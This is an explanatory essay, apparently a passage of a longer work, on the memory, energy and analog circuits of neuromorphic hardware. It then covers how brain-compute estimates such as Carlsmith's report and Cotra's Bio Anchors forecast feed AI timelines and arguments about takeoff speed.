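A shared adder has to fetch its numbers from memory, and the energy this takes depends on the size of the memory block. Yousefzadeh and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in a 22-nanometre process.

| Type of memory | Energy | Area per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Small register files | under 5 femtojoules per bit | over 2 square micrometres |
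| Static memory, 1 kilobit to 1 megabit | about 5 to 80 femtojoules per bit, rising with size | falls as the block grows |
| Magnetic memory, 1 to 100 megabits | thousands of femtojoules per read | under 0.1 square micrometres above 80 megabits |

Large memory blocks use more energy because they have longer wires to charge, while small blocks take up more area per bit because they need almost as much supporting circuitry. One square centimetre of register files holds at most 50 million bits, enough for 10 million 5-bit weights. The densest magnetic memory fits more than 200 million weights in the same area. It also keeps its contents without power, but writing takes 20 to 30 times as much energy as reading.

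For each spike that reaches a synapse with a 5-bit weight, the machine moves 37 bits: 5 for the weight, and 16 each to read and write the neuron's running total. If writing static memory takes as much energy as reading it, moving these bits takes 185 to 3,000 femtojoules, depending on the size of the memory block. An 8-bit multiplication and addition takes only about 19 femtojoules, by Murmann's figures.

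Making every block small requires more cores, which have to exchange more messages, and a larger chip, which leaks more current even when idle. The larger chip is also more expensive, because a manufacturing defect is more likely to ruin it. Yousefzadeh and colleagues suggest using several kinds of memory, with small registers for values that change constantly and dense magnetic or resistive memory for weights that rarely change. Software can also group spikes. If ten spikes reach the same neuron in one time step, the machine can read and write the neuron's total once instead of ten times, which reduces memory traffic from 370 bits to 82.

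TrueNorth wastes energy when few spikes arrive, because its cores read every row of their grids once a millisecond regardless of activity. Neckar and colleagues calculate that when neurons fire 20 times a second, the chip reads 80 bits for each synaptic operation, although each synapse has only one bit. At the brain's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, it would read 1,600 to 16,000 bits per operation. A machine that fetches weights only when a spike arrives avoids this waste, but it needs another way to find the weights.

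### Storing where each connection leads

A machine that works from a list of connections has to store the receiving neuron's address with each weight. The address takes 37 bits, which Nowinski (2024) rounds up to 5 bytes in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. His most compact model uses another 4 bytes to identify the two contact points, so each synapse takes 9 bytes, not counting its weight.

Some compression is possible even if the connections are completely random. The order of the synapses in a neuron's list doesn't matter, so a program can sort the addresses and store only the gap between one and the next. For N neurons with k outgoing synapses each, the minimum is about

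log₂(eN/k) bits per synapse,

where e is about 2.718. With 86 billion neurons, this comes to 28 bits for 1,000 synapses per neuron and 24.5 bits for 10,000. The address still takes about five times as many bits as a 5-bit weight.

Structure in the network saves more bits. If 90% of connections stay within a neighbourhood of 100,000 neurons, each of those needs only a 17-bit address plus one bit to mark it as short. The other 10% need the full 37 bits plus the marker, so the average is 20 bits.

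A grid like TrueNorth's needs no addresses inside a core, because a synapse's position identifies both of its neurons. But it stores a bit for every possible pair of neurons, whether or not they are connected. For a row of 256 crossings with 1-bit weights, a list of 8-bit addresses would take less memory than the grid if there were fewer than 32 connections. A single grid for the whole brain would have 7.4e21 crossings, at least 7 million times the number of synapses, so the neurons have to be split among many cores, and spikes that leave a core still need an address. If each of these spikes reaches 256 neurons in the next core, its 37-bit address adds only 0.14 bits per synapse. The saving depends on how tightly an axon's synapses cluster, and there is none if the axon makes only one synapse in each place it reaches.

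The table shows how many synapses would fit in Loihi 2's synaptic memory if each one stored more information. The last column gives the chip's total transistor count divided by that number.

| Stored for each synapse | Bits | Synapses per chip | Transistors per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of synapses | 1.1 | 120 million | 19 |
| 5-bit weight | 5 | 27 million | 86 |
| 8-bit weight | 8 | 17 million | 137 |
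| 5-bit weight and full address | 42 | 3.2 million | 720 |
| 16-bit weight for learning and full address | 53 | 2.5 million | 910 |

The second view is right that sharing arithmetic circuits greatly reduces the number of transistors. But a synapse with a graded weight and an unrestricted choice of target would again need hundreds of transistors, nearly all for memory. Denser memory, such as dynamic memory, would lower the count.

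### How a crossbar works

Designers of analog hardware try to avoid the memory traffic with in-memory computing. One operation in a crossbar, a grid of memristors or similar cells, takes five steps.

1. A circuit writes the weights by setting each cell's conductance. In resistive memory, a voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting filament. In phase-change memory, a pulse of heat switches part of the material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered one that conducts poorly.
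2. The inputs arrive as voltage pulses on the rows. For a many-valued input, the length of the pulse can represent the number.
3. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight. Suppose a column has cells of 10, 40 and 25 microsiemens, and spikes put 0.2 volts on the first and third rows. These two cells pass 2 and 5 microamperes.
4. The currents add up on the column wire, which carries 7 microamperes. If a reference column for negative weights carries 4, the difference is 3.
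5. A converter turns the result into a digital number, or an analog neuron collects the current on a capacitor and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold.

IBM's HERMES, a 64-core research chip, computes with phase-change memory. According to Katti and colleagues, it performs up to 63.1 trillion operations a second at low precision. Reading the cells more precisely cuts this to 16.1 trillion and takes about four times as much energy per operation.

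Crossbar cells are also mismatched. If each conductance in the example is off by about 10%, the errors in the two currents are 0.2 and 0.5 microamperes, which combine to 0.54, or nearly 8% of the total. With 100 equal currents, the combined error would be 1%. A network can also adapt to fixed errors during training, which makes them easier to handle than noise.

Drift is harder to correct because it changes with time. In phase-change cells, the disordered material keeps settling after each write and conducts less and less. In a common model, conductance falls in proportion to t^−0.05, where t is the time since writing, so a cell loses 43% of its conductance between one second and one day, and 58% by the end of a year. Multiplying each column's output by a single factor can correct the average drift, but cells drift at different rates, so some error remains until the machine rewrites the weights.

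The size of a crossbar is also fixed, and a network that doesn't fill it leaves cells unused. Yousefzadeh and colleagues expect this wasted area to cancel some of the energy savings. They also point out that the multiplication happens inside the array, but the result is usually added to a neuron's stored state outside it.

### Learning with few levels

*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists how many distinct conductance levels researchers have achieved in different devices. Five kinds of resistive memory have between 4 and 50, and phase-change memory has about 200. Devices that move ions in and out of a channel have reached 1,000 to 7,100, but manufacturers can't yet make them reliably in standard chip processes. One of the resistive devices has 26 levels, which is also the number of distinct synapse sizes Bartol and colleagues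 found in the rat hippocampus.

That many levels may be enough to store a finished network, but training usually needs at least 8 bits, or 256 levels. Analog hardware makes small changes by random rounding, sending full-size pulses only some of the time. Larger steps between levels make these changes noisier. The cells also respond unequally to pulses that raise and lower their conductance, which biases the result.

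Li and colleagues build each weight from several low-precision cells on separate arrays. If each cell has four levels, 0 to 3, and the second cell's output counts a quarter as much as the first's, two cells can represent 16 values, from 0 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25. Eight cells scaled the same way could in principle represent 65,536. Each array is trained to correct the error left by the coarser arrays before it.

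They tested the method in simulations of ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly. Tiki-Taka, an earlier analog method, accumulates changes on a second array, and its second version adds a digital filter. The mixed-precision method calculates the changes digitally and then writes them to the analog cells.

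| Photographs and levels per cell | Tiki-Taka, version 1 | Tiki-Taka, version 2 | Mixed precision | Eight arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, 4 levels | 11.7 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| 10 categories, 16 levels | 58.0 | 84.3 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| 100 categories, 4 levels | 9.8 | 11.3 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| 100 categories, 16 levels | 26.7 | 65.2 | 73.2 | 72.2 |

With eight arrays, the network came within 3 points of the mixed-precision method, and Li and colleagues estimate that each update would be more than 30 times faster. Each weight needs eight cells, or 16 if each cell has its own reference cell for negative values. They simulated only the network's later layers in analog and haven't tested the method on a chip. The results suggest that a network can learn using coarse cells, but needs more than one per synapse.

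### Reading the result

Converters and amplifiers can take up more space and use more power than the crossbar. A column of many memristors may carry up to several milliamperes, while a small analog neuron needs nanoamperes. *A Time-Based Readout for Vector-Matrix Multiplication in Fully Analog Memristive SNNs* (Mateu-Barriendos, Gómez-Pau and colleagues, 2026) describes a readout that measures a voltage to avoid scaling down the current.

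Their circuit sends a fixed current of 25 microamperes into a column. The more the active cells conduct, the lower the voltage:

V = I / Σ_i X_i G_i,

where I is the fixed current, X_i is 1 if input i has a spike and 0 otherwise, and G_i is the conductance of its cell. One active cell of 0.2 millisiemens gives 125 millivolts, and ten give 12.5. A second circuit turns a lower voltage into a longer pulse, during which a current of 25 nanoamperes charges the neuron. This readout takes less than a twentieth of the area of a comparable one that scales down the current.

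Each operation uses 129 picojoules (129,000 femtojoules). Mateu-Barriendos and colleagues call this a synaptic operation, but it reads a whole column of ten synapses. If all ten receive a spike, the energy is about 13 picojoules each, and if only one does, it is the full 129. Nearly all the energy drives current through the column for 2.5 microseconds, and the column draws that current even when no spikes arrive. Switching the current off between spikes would save energy.

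The circuit also doesn't add its inputs exactly. With ten active inputs, the neuron fired 66,800 times a second, less than six times its rate of 11,800 with one. Random differences between components would make the pulse length vary by about 14% at the highest conductance. These results all come from simulations of a finished layout in a 130-nanometre process, which the team has sent for manufacture. A larger simulated network with ten levels per weight classified sample images of digits the same way as its software version. The design shows that an analog neuron can work without a conventional converter, but this one uses much more energy than the digital chips.

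Katti and colleagues consider converters a less serious problem for HERMES than the variation between phase-change cells and the limited density of weights. In an array with hundreds of rows, many synapses share each converter, while the circuit in the 2026 simulation divides its energy among at most ten synapses.

### One transistor as a synapse or a neuron

Pazos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic and neural behaviours in a standard silicon transistor*, reduced the hardware much further by changing how an ordinary transistor is grounded. Engineers normally ground the silicon under a transistor so that stray charge can escape. The team left this connection open or controlled it with a second transistor.

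At a high enough voltage, fast electrons knock other charges loose in the silicon. Positive charge then builds up under the transistor, making it conduct more, which releases still more charge. The current jumps, much as a neuron fires, then falls as the charge leaks away. The second transistor sets how fast the charge leaks.

With the connection fully open, some charge also gets trapped in the insulating layer under the gate and changes the transistor's resistance for much longer. The team measured at least six resistance levels (2.6 bits) that stayed stable for nearly three hours. In a faster mode, the transistor had up to 14 levels, and its resistance drifted back over 1 to 100 milliseconds, similar to some short-lived changes in real synapses.

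The companion article *Single-transistor-based electronic neurons and synapses* says a single transistor could in principle replace the six-transistor memory cell that serves as a two-level synapse. In TrueNorth, that would reduce the number of transistors per synapse only from 21 to about 13, because half of them aren't in memory cells. The device could save more if it also did the multiplication, but it would then need the same kind of readout as a crossbar.

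The synapse survived more than 100,000 switches between two levels, and the tests didn't establish when it would fail. At one switch a second, it would reach that number in 28 hours. When used as a neuron, a transistor 1 micrometre wide used at least 415 picojoules each time it fired. That isn't comparable to the energy of a synaptic operation, since one firing can serve thousands of synapses. Pazos and colleagues tested single transistors and pairs, not a network. They note that earlier devices took at least seven years to get from the first artificial neuron or synapse to a working network.

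### Combining analog neurons with digital weights

A memristor can hold a weight, but a circuit also needs a capacitor to spread the effect of a spike over time. D'Agostino, Massarotto and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Memcapacitor-Memristor Memory for Synaptic Weights and Neuron Temporal Dynamics*, made both from the same layers of material. Each device starts as an adjustable capacitor, and a single high-voltage step permanently turns it into a memristor. Each capacitor they tested covered 100 square micrometres, about a thousand times the area of a biological synapse. After repeated reading, the capacitance could be adjusted by only 5%. In simulations of spoken-digit recognition, the natural variation between capacitors raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, probably because different neurons then responded over different periods.

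Braindrop, which Neckar and colleagues built, also makes use of variation between its neurons. It has 4,096 analog neurons in 0.65 square millimetres, with digital weights and digital spikes. Because its transistors are small and carry tiny currents, each neuron responds differently to the same input. Software measures these responses and finds the weights that best produce the desired output. The differences are useful because identical neurons would all supply the same information.

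Braindrop also stores far fewer weights than a fully connected network would. Linking 256 neurons to another 256 normally takes 65,536 weights. If four numbers can summarise the signal passing between them, the chip needs only 1,024 weights to calculate those numbers, plus a sparse set of connections to distribute them. Counting everything it stores for this purpose, it uses 0.16 bits per equivalent synapse, a tenth of TrueNorth's figure. Much of the chip's efficiency therefore comes from the structure of the network rather than from analog circuits. It would lose this advantage if every synapse had an independent weight.

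### Energy per synaptic operation

The next table compares energy in picojoules. For the first six chips, each figure is the power that Katti and colleagues list, divided by the chip's highest number of operations per second. For some chips they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so a synapse may need two. The biological figures are based on an assumed average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

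| Hardware | Picojoules per operation | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (digital) | 0.07 | whole chip at peak speed |
| SpiNNaker2 (digital) | 0.16 | whole chip at peak speed |
| Nvidia H100 (digital) | 0.18 | whole processor at peak 8-bit speed, counting the zeros it skips |
| TrueNorth (digital) | 2.5 | whole chip, 1-bit synapses |
| HERMES (phase-change crossbar) | 0.10 to 0.40 | whole chip at peak speed, low and high precision |
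| BrainScaleS-2 (analog neurons and synapses) | 108 | whole chip at peak speed |
| Braindrop (analog neurons, digital weights) | 0.38 | energy divided by the operations a fully connected network would need |
| Memristor column by Mateu-Barriendos and colleagues | 13 to 129 | simulated column and readout, with ten or one active synapses |
| Human brain | 0.012 to 1.2 | all 12 watts, divided by all spike arrivals |
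| Human cortex | 0.02 to 0.2 | 3 watts for grey matter, including communication and learning |
| Human cortex, computation only | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.05 watts of the same budget |

The cortical figures use Nowinski's count of 1.5e14 synapses and an energy budget that Katti and colleagues cite. In that budget, communication uses 1.67 of the 3 watts and computation uses 0.05. The energy per operation is therefore about 60 times higher if it includes all 3 watts instead of computation alone. Comparing the brain's total energy with only the energy of a chip's arithmetic would make the chip look far too efficient.

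The chips also look more efficient at peak speed than they would at the pace of a brain. If each of Hala Point's 128 billion synapses received one spike a second while the system drew its maximum power of 2,600 watts, each spike arrival would take 20,000 picojoules. It would probably use less power at that pace, but the example shows why a digital chip has to stay busy to be efficient. Intel says Loihi 2 can run networks up to 5,000 times faster than biological neurons, so one chip could in principle use the spare time to simulate many more synapses, but it would need enough memory to store them.

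Analog hardware has shown no clear advantage in these measurements so far. HERMES uses about as much energy per operation as the best digital chips, though two of them, Loihi 2 and the H100, have smaller transistors. BrainScaleS-2 uses far more. Li and colleagues cite an experimental analog chip that needs less than 0.005 picojoules per operation, which suggests that large improvements are possible. The main argument for combining analog and digital is that it avoids memory traffic. A peak-speed figure for a small chip is a poor test of this, because most of a brain-scale machine's weights would be on other chips.

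## What this does to estimates of brain-scale compute

Forecasters often reduce a brain to one number, the FLOP/s a computer would need to match it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates that run from 1e12 to 1e28. Most of this spread comes from differences in how small the modelled parts are and how often the computer updates each one. Those choices depend partly on whether the parts signal with spikes or with continuous quantities. Disagreement about how many distinct weights a synapse can have accounts for little of the spread.

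### From the retina to brain emulation

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's compute without modeling synapses. According to Carlsmith, he estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's work with 1e9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 1e14 for the whole brain. It doesn't matter for this method whether retinal cells use graded voltages, as long as the program produces the right output. But the result depends on how closely the program has to match the retina. Some neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells take at least 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. At 1e7 each, the retina's roughly one million output cells would take 1e13 FLOP/s, and Moravec's scaling would give 1e18 for the brain. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

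The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 he assumed 100 trillion, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2e16 calculations a second. Each connection would then calculate at least 200 times as often as the average neuron fires. In 2005 he gave an upper bound of 1e19, which allowed 1,000 calculations per signal at each synapse to cover interactions in the dendrites. At one spike a second, the same allowance would give 1e17.

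In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal processes and not just its abilities. AI Impacts lists their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. Simulating a network of spiking neurons would take 1e18 FLOP/s. Tracking the electrical state of thousands of compartments in every neuron would take 1e22 FLOP/s, and adding the chemistry of each compartment would take 1e25 FLOP/s.

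Even the lowest of these assumes that the computer updates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith notes that the 1e18 doesn't fit the method behind their other figures, which would give 1e19 (1e15 synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 steps a second). If the computer updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, once a second on average, the total would be 1e16.

Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a model in which continuous numbers represent the activity of whole groups of neurons. It needs only 1e15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure for spiking neurons, because it has far fewer connections and takes longer time steps. Continuous quantities therefore take a lot of compute when there are a great many of them and they change quickly, not simply because they are continuous.

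AI Impacts also estimated the brain's compute from how fast signals travel between its parts. Some computer benchmarks measure how many links in a network a machine can follow each second. The brain follows an estimated 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 links per second, and computers with that capacity typically perform 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. The comparison holds only if brains and supercomputers balance communication and arithmetic in the same way, which AI Impacts hasn't checked.

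### Why Carlsmith settled on 1e15

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that it is more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thought it less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s. Both figures assume enough memory and the right software, and the software may be very hard to create.

His central figure is in the middle of the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s that he budgeted for synapses, firing and learning. He also had reasons to think the true requirement might be lower. Counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate how much it computes. Nvidia's V100 processor has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s the chip can actually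 perform.

The same may be true of synapses. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same signal. A digital computer doesn't need that redundancy. If a model could represent such a network with ten numbers, it would need far fewer operations than one that adds up the input at every synapse. Carlsmith wrote that he would have investigated this possibility first with more time.

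The figure of 1e21 is close to a limit from physics. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 12 watts could erase at most about 4e21 bits a second. An ordinary digital FLOP erases many bits, so a brain that computed by similar steps couldn't do more than 1e21 of them a second. But this limit applies only to the brain's own computation. If an analog process in a dendrite has a result that no shorter calculation can reproduce, a digital simulation of it could take more FLOPs than the process erases bits. Carlsmith found some versions of the argument from this limit persuasive and thinks the compute requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

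### Changing one assumption at a time

The first row of the table assumes that 1e14 synapses each receive one spike a second and that each spike takes one addition, which gives 1e14 operations a second. Each later row changes only one assumption. If the change concerns how neurons fire, the row adds the new computation to the original 1e14.

| Assumption changed | Operations per second | Multiple of the starting figure |
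|---|---|---|
| None | 1e14 | 1 |
| Weights have 8 bits instead of 4 | 1e14 | 1 |
| The sending cell's voltage scales the effect of each spike | 2e14 | 2 |
| The network learns by gradient descent | 2e14 | 2 |
| Izhikevich's model updates every neuron each millisecond | 1.2e15 | 12 |
| Every cortical neuron has 25 dendritic subunits, updated each millisecond | 4.5e15 | 45 |
| Each spike takes 100 FLOPs | 1e16 | 100 |
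| The computer updates every synapse each millisecond | 1e17 | 1,000 |
| A compact network imitates each cortical neuron, and Izhikevich's model the rest | 1.6e17 | 1,600 |
| A seven-layer network imitates every neuron | 2e21 | 20 million |

Precision does not affect the total, because one addition counts as one operation whatever the length of the numbers. Analog-digital transmission, the best-documented graded effect in the cortex, only doubles it. The thousandfold increases come from continuous updating and detailed dendrite models.

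Continuous updating raises the total compute a thousandfold only if every synapse is graded, meaning that it responds continuously. If 1% are graded, the total rises elevenfold. An even smaller increase is plausible, because cortical synapses need a spike to start transmission.

Dendrites are a more serious source of uncertainty. Of the large increases, the one for the compact network has the best evidence, but the simulated cell it imitates may include details that don't affect what the brain can do. The range from 45 to 1,600 is a fairer summary of what is known about dendrites than the 20 million in the last row.

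Two other kinds of signal would change the table very little. Glial cells support neurons and may also process information, and the brain has about as many of them as neurons. Carlsmith reasons that if a glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, including them would less than double the budget. Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. Their concentrations are graded, but releasing one packet can take several hundred spikes. If every neuron released a packet every three seconds and modelling each packet took 1,000 operations, the total would be about 3e13 operations a second, less than a third of the starting figure.

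The effects of these changes also multiply. Updating every synapse each millisecond with 100 operations takes 1e19 operations a second, although neither change alone takes the total above 1e17. Two estimates based on the same measured facts may therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 solely because of how the computer does the calculation.

### Equal FLOP/s in unequal machines

A FLOP/s figure doesn't measure the size of the machine. Suppose two designs both perform the starting figure of 1e14 additions a second. One gives each synapse its own 500-transistor circuit, for a total of 5e16 transistors. The other shares 100,000 fast adders among all the synapses, for a total of 45 million transistors. The first design uses about a billion times as many transistors for arithmetic, but both have the same FLOP/s rating.

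Memory removes most of that difference. The shared design has to store a 5-bit weight and a 37-bit address for each synapse, which takes 525 terabytes in total. Static memory of that size needs 2.5e16 transistors, so the whole machine has half as many transistors as the first, rather than a billionth as many. With dynamic memory, it has about a twelfth as many. Comparing the designs by FLOP/s would show neither this saving nor how much memory limits it.

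For the same number of additions, the energy used depends on where the memory is. For each spike arrival, the shared design reads 42 bits of weight and address, then reads and writes a 16-bit running total. If all this data were stored in the smallest memory blocks, at 5 femtojoules per bit, the machine would use about 37 watts. If the weights and addresses had to travel one centimetre from another chip, moving them would take about 4,200 watts, by Cannell's figures for wiring.

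*Brain Efficiency* applies this to graphics processors. Cannell estimates that one processor from 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Reading all the weights once, from memory about 3 centimetres away, takes nearly 3,000 joules, so 100 passes a second would use about 300 kilowatts. Changing the update rule so that the machine reads a weight only when a spike arrives, once a second on average, would reduce this to 3 kilowatts.

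Holding the network would take about 1,000 of these processors, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. Cannell still expects each copy to use orders of magnitude more energy than a brain. But if the processors could read each weight once for all 1,000 copies, each copy's share of the 300 kilowatts would fall to 300 watts. This works for copies of an AI system, which have identical weights, but it wouldn't work for 1,000 simulated people, whose weights would differ.

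The price per FLOP/s also varies. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100 cost about $10,000 for 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion for 4e17 FLOP/s. Fugaku was therefore 25 times as expensive per FLOP/s, partly because its price included the cost of developing the technology.

### How brain estimates became dates

Carlsmith wrote his report to help Open Philanthropy predict when advanced AI would arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the forecast worked and why the date it predicted was too late. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human abilities, then calculated when the industry could afford that much.

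Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOPs per image but took about 1e19 to train. Training compute also depends on how long the system must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Suppose a system runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and has to practise a task 10 billion times. If each attempt lasts one second, training takes 1e25 FLOPs, and if each lasts an hour, it takes 3.6e28. Training GPT-3, the language model that was the most advanced AI system when Cotra made her forecast, took about 1e23 FLOPs.

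Cotra took a weighted average of several reference points, or anchors, rather than relying on a single estimate of the brain's compute. Some anchors were based on tasks of different lengths, and one was based on all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She then projected growth in spending and improvements in hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. Her median date for human-level AI was in the early 2050s.

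An error in the synapse estimate shifts such a date less than its size suggests, because available computation grows exponentially. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold each year. It actually grew 10.7-fold each year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. The table assumes constant growth and shows how much longer the industry would need if training required more compute by the factors in the sensitivity table.

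| Increase in compute required | Delay at 3.6-fold growth (years) | Delay at 10.7-fold growth (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 million times | 13.1 | 7.1 |

These delays would be longer if a larger model also needed more training data, or if growth slowed. Even so, updating every synapse each millisecond, the most compute-intensive way of treating synapses as analog, would delay the date by only three to five years.

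The growth rate mattered more. The forecast described in the essay has to cross twelve orders of magnitude of computation, which takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's main error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when they became three times as efficient each year. She had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months, and had assumed that progress on more general AI would be slower. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more left to improve.

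Two changes to the model moved its median earlier without requiring a new estimate of the brain's compute. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's version, which moved it to 2030.

Critics had objected to the model before these results came in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. The essay concludes that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, but that he was right to expect AI sooner. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though complicated, depended on just one or two assumptions, mainly that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also pointed out that Cotra had done little research on algorithms,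 as she had said herself. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed numbers. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now considered most likely.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Treating the estimates as bounds suits the evidence from brains, because Carlsmith was looking for a compute budget that is big enough, not the smallest that would work. Such a budget can help set a latest plausible date, but it can't rule out an early one, since a better method might need much less compute. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* argues more harshly that Open Philanthropy and its allies let badly founded timelines, such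 as Cotra's, guide their funding. That criticism is about how people used the forecast, and it would apply however much compute it takes to model a synapse.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She now works at METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert.

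Such measurements have partly replaced estimates of brain compute as the starting point for forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that originally used METR's results to set the compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Success on test tasks may not carry over to real work, but these forecasts don't depend on how many operations a synapse performs.

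### Does an efficient brain rule out a fast takeoff?

Cannell used his claim that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency to predict the speed of takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to far greater abilities. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, he argues, hardware could become a million times more efficient after matching it. That might take two decades at ordinary rates, but AI systems that designed better hardware could do it much faster. If the brain is near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, and takeoff will be slower.

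He also expects efficient AI to resemble a brain, with memory and computation in the same place, and to run slowly when energy is limited. A brain-like machine running at the brain's maximum of about 1,000 spikes a second would use about 10 watts. If power rose in proportion to speed, it would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. A brain-sized machine using 10 kilowatts would give off about as much heat per unit of surface as a 2021 graphics processor, which large heatsinks and fans can cool. At 10 megawatts, it would get hotter than the surface of the sun.

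This argument implies a limit on the energy efficiency of hardware, but AI can improve in other ways. Cannell says he doesn't directly address software efficiency, which is where Cotra's forecast went most wrong. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips can train an equally capable system with 1/27 of the computation. An AI system that improved algorithms faster than people do could cause a fast takeoff without new hardware.

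One of Cannell's critics pointed out that a company can also use more power than a brain does. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a machine on 10 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, costs a dollar an hour. One gigawatt would supply 100 million machines as efficient as a brain, or 100,000 that were a thousand times less efficient. Even if hardware stopped improving when it matched the brain, the number of such machines could grow as fast as companies could build chips and power plants.

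Useful AI also doesn't have to repeat the brain's operations. Carlsmith's V100 example shows that many of a machine's physical events may not matter to its task. If this is true of synapses, a program could do the same work with fewer operations, and the minimum energy for each synaptic operation would not limit it. If instead the brain's methods are close to the best possible, Cannell's conclusion becomes stronger. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods to be nearly optimal, and to use most of its resources, on at least some tasks. For those tasks, hardware efficiency would be a constraint.

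Cannell's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that hardware will become a million times more energy-efficient than a brain while doing the same operations. This is narrower than his own conclusion, because the argument has little bearing on how quickly better algorithms, more chips and more electricity could increase what AI can do.

### What digital AI can already do

By late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or decades. The results of these tasks are easy to check, and the work doesn't need many new ideas. The paper also raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, nearly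 double the earlier figure.

These AI systems run on digital chips, increasingly with low-precision arithmetic. One of Nvidia's models fixed as many software bugs with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Much expert work is therefore possible without analog hardware or finely graded signals. The evidence is strongest for software, where a program can check the answer, and weaker for work that is hard to judge or involves handling physical objects.

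The amount of computation is also low compared with the brain estimates. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model uses 55 billion parameters for each token. At one multiplication and one addition per parameter, that is 1.1e11 FLOPs, so a copy that produced 100 tokens a second would need about 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Training took much more computation. Just running the model on its 20 trillion training tokens would take 2.2e24 FLOPs, more than twice what a brain would perform in 30 years at 1e15 FLOP/s.

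The language model's success shows that some of the brain's abilities are possible at 1e13 operations a second, but the brain may use many more to produce the same result. The model may solve the same problem by a different method, having learned from far more text than anyone could read. It also doesn't have to control a body or keep changing its weights as it works. A better algorithm might need fewer than 1e13 operations a second.

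Copying a particular brain is a different problem, because it requires measuring the strength of each synapse and the properties of each cell, which a map of connections doesn't give. Scientists have had such a map for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no one had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. A human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses to measure. Precision made no difference to the operation count, but it would matter a great deal here, because an error in measuring a synapse's strength could change how the copy behaves.
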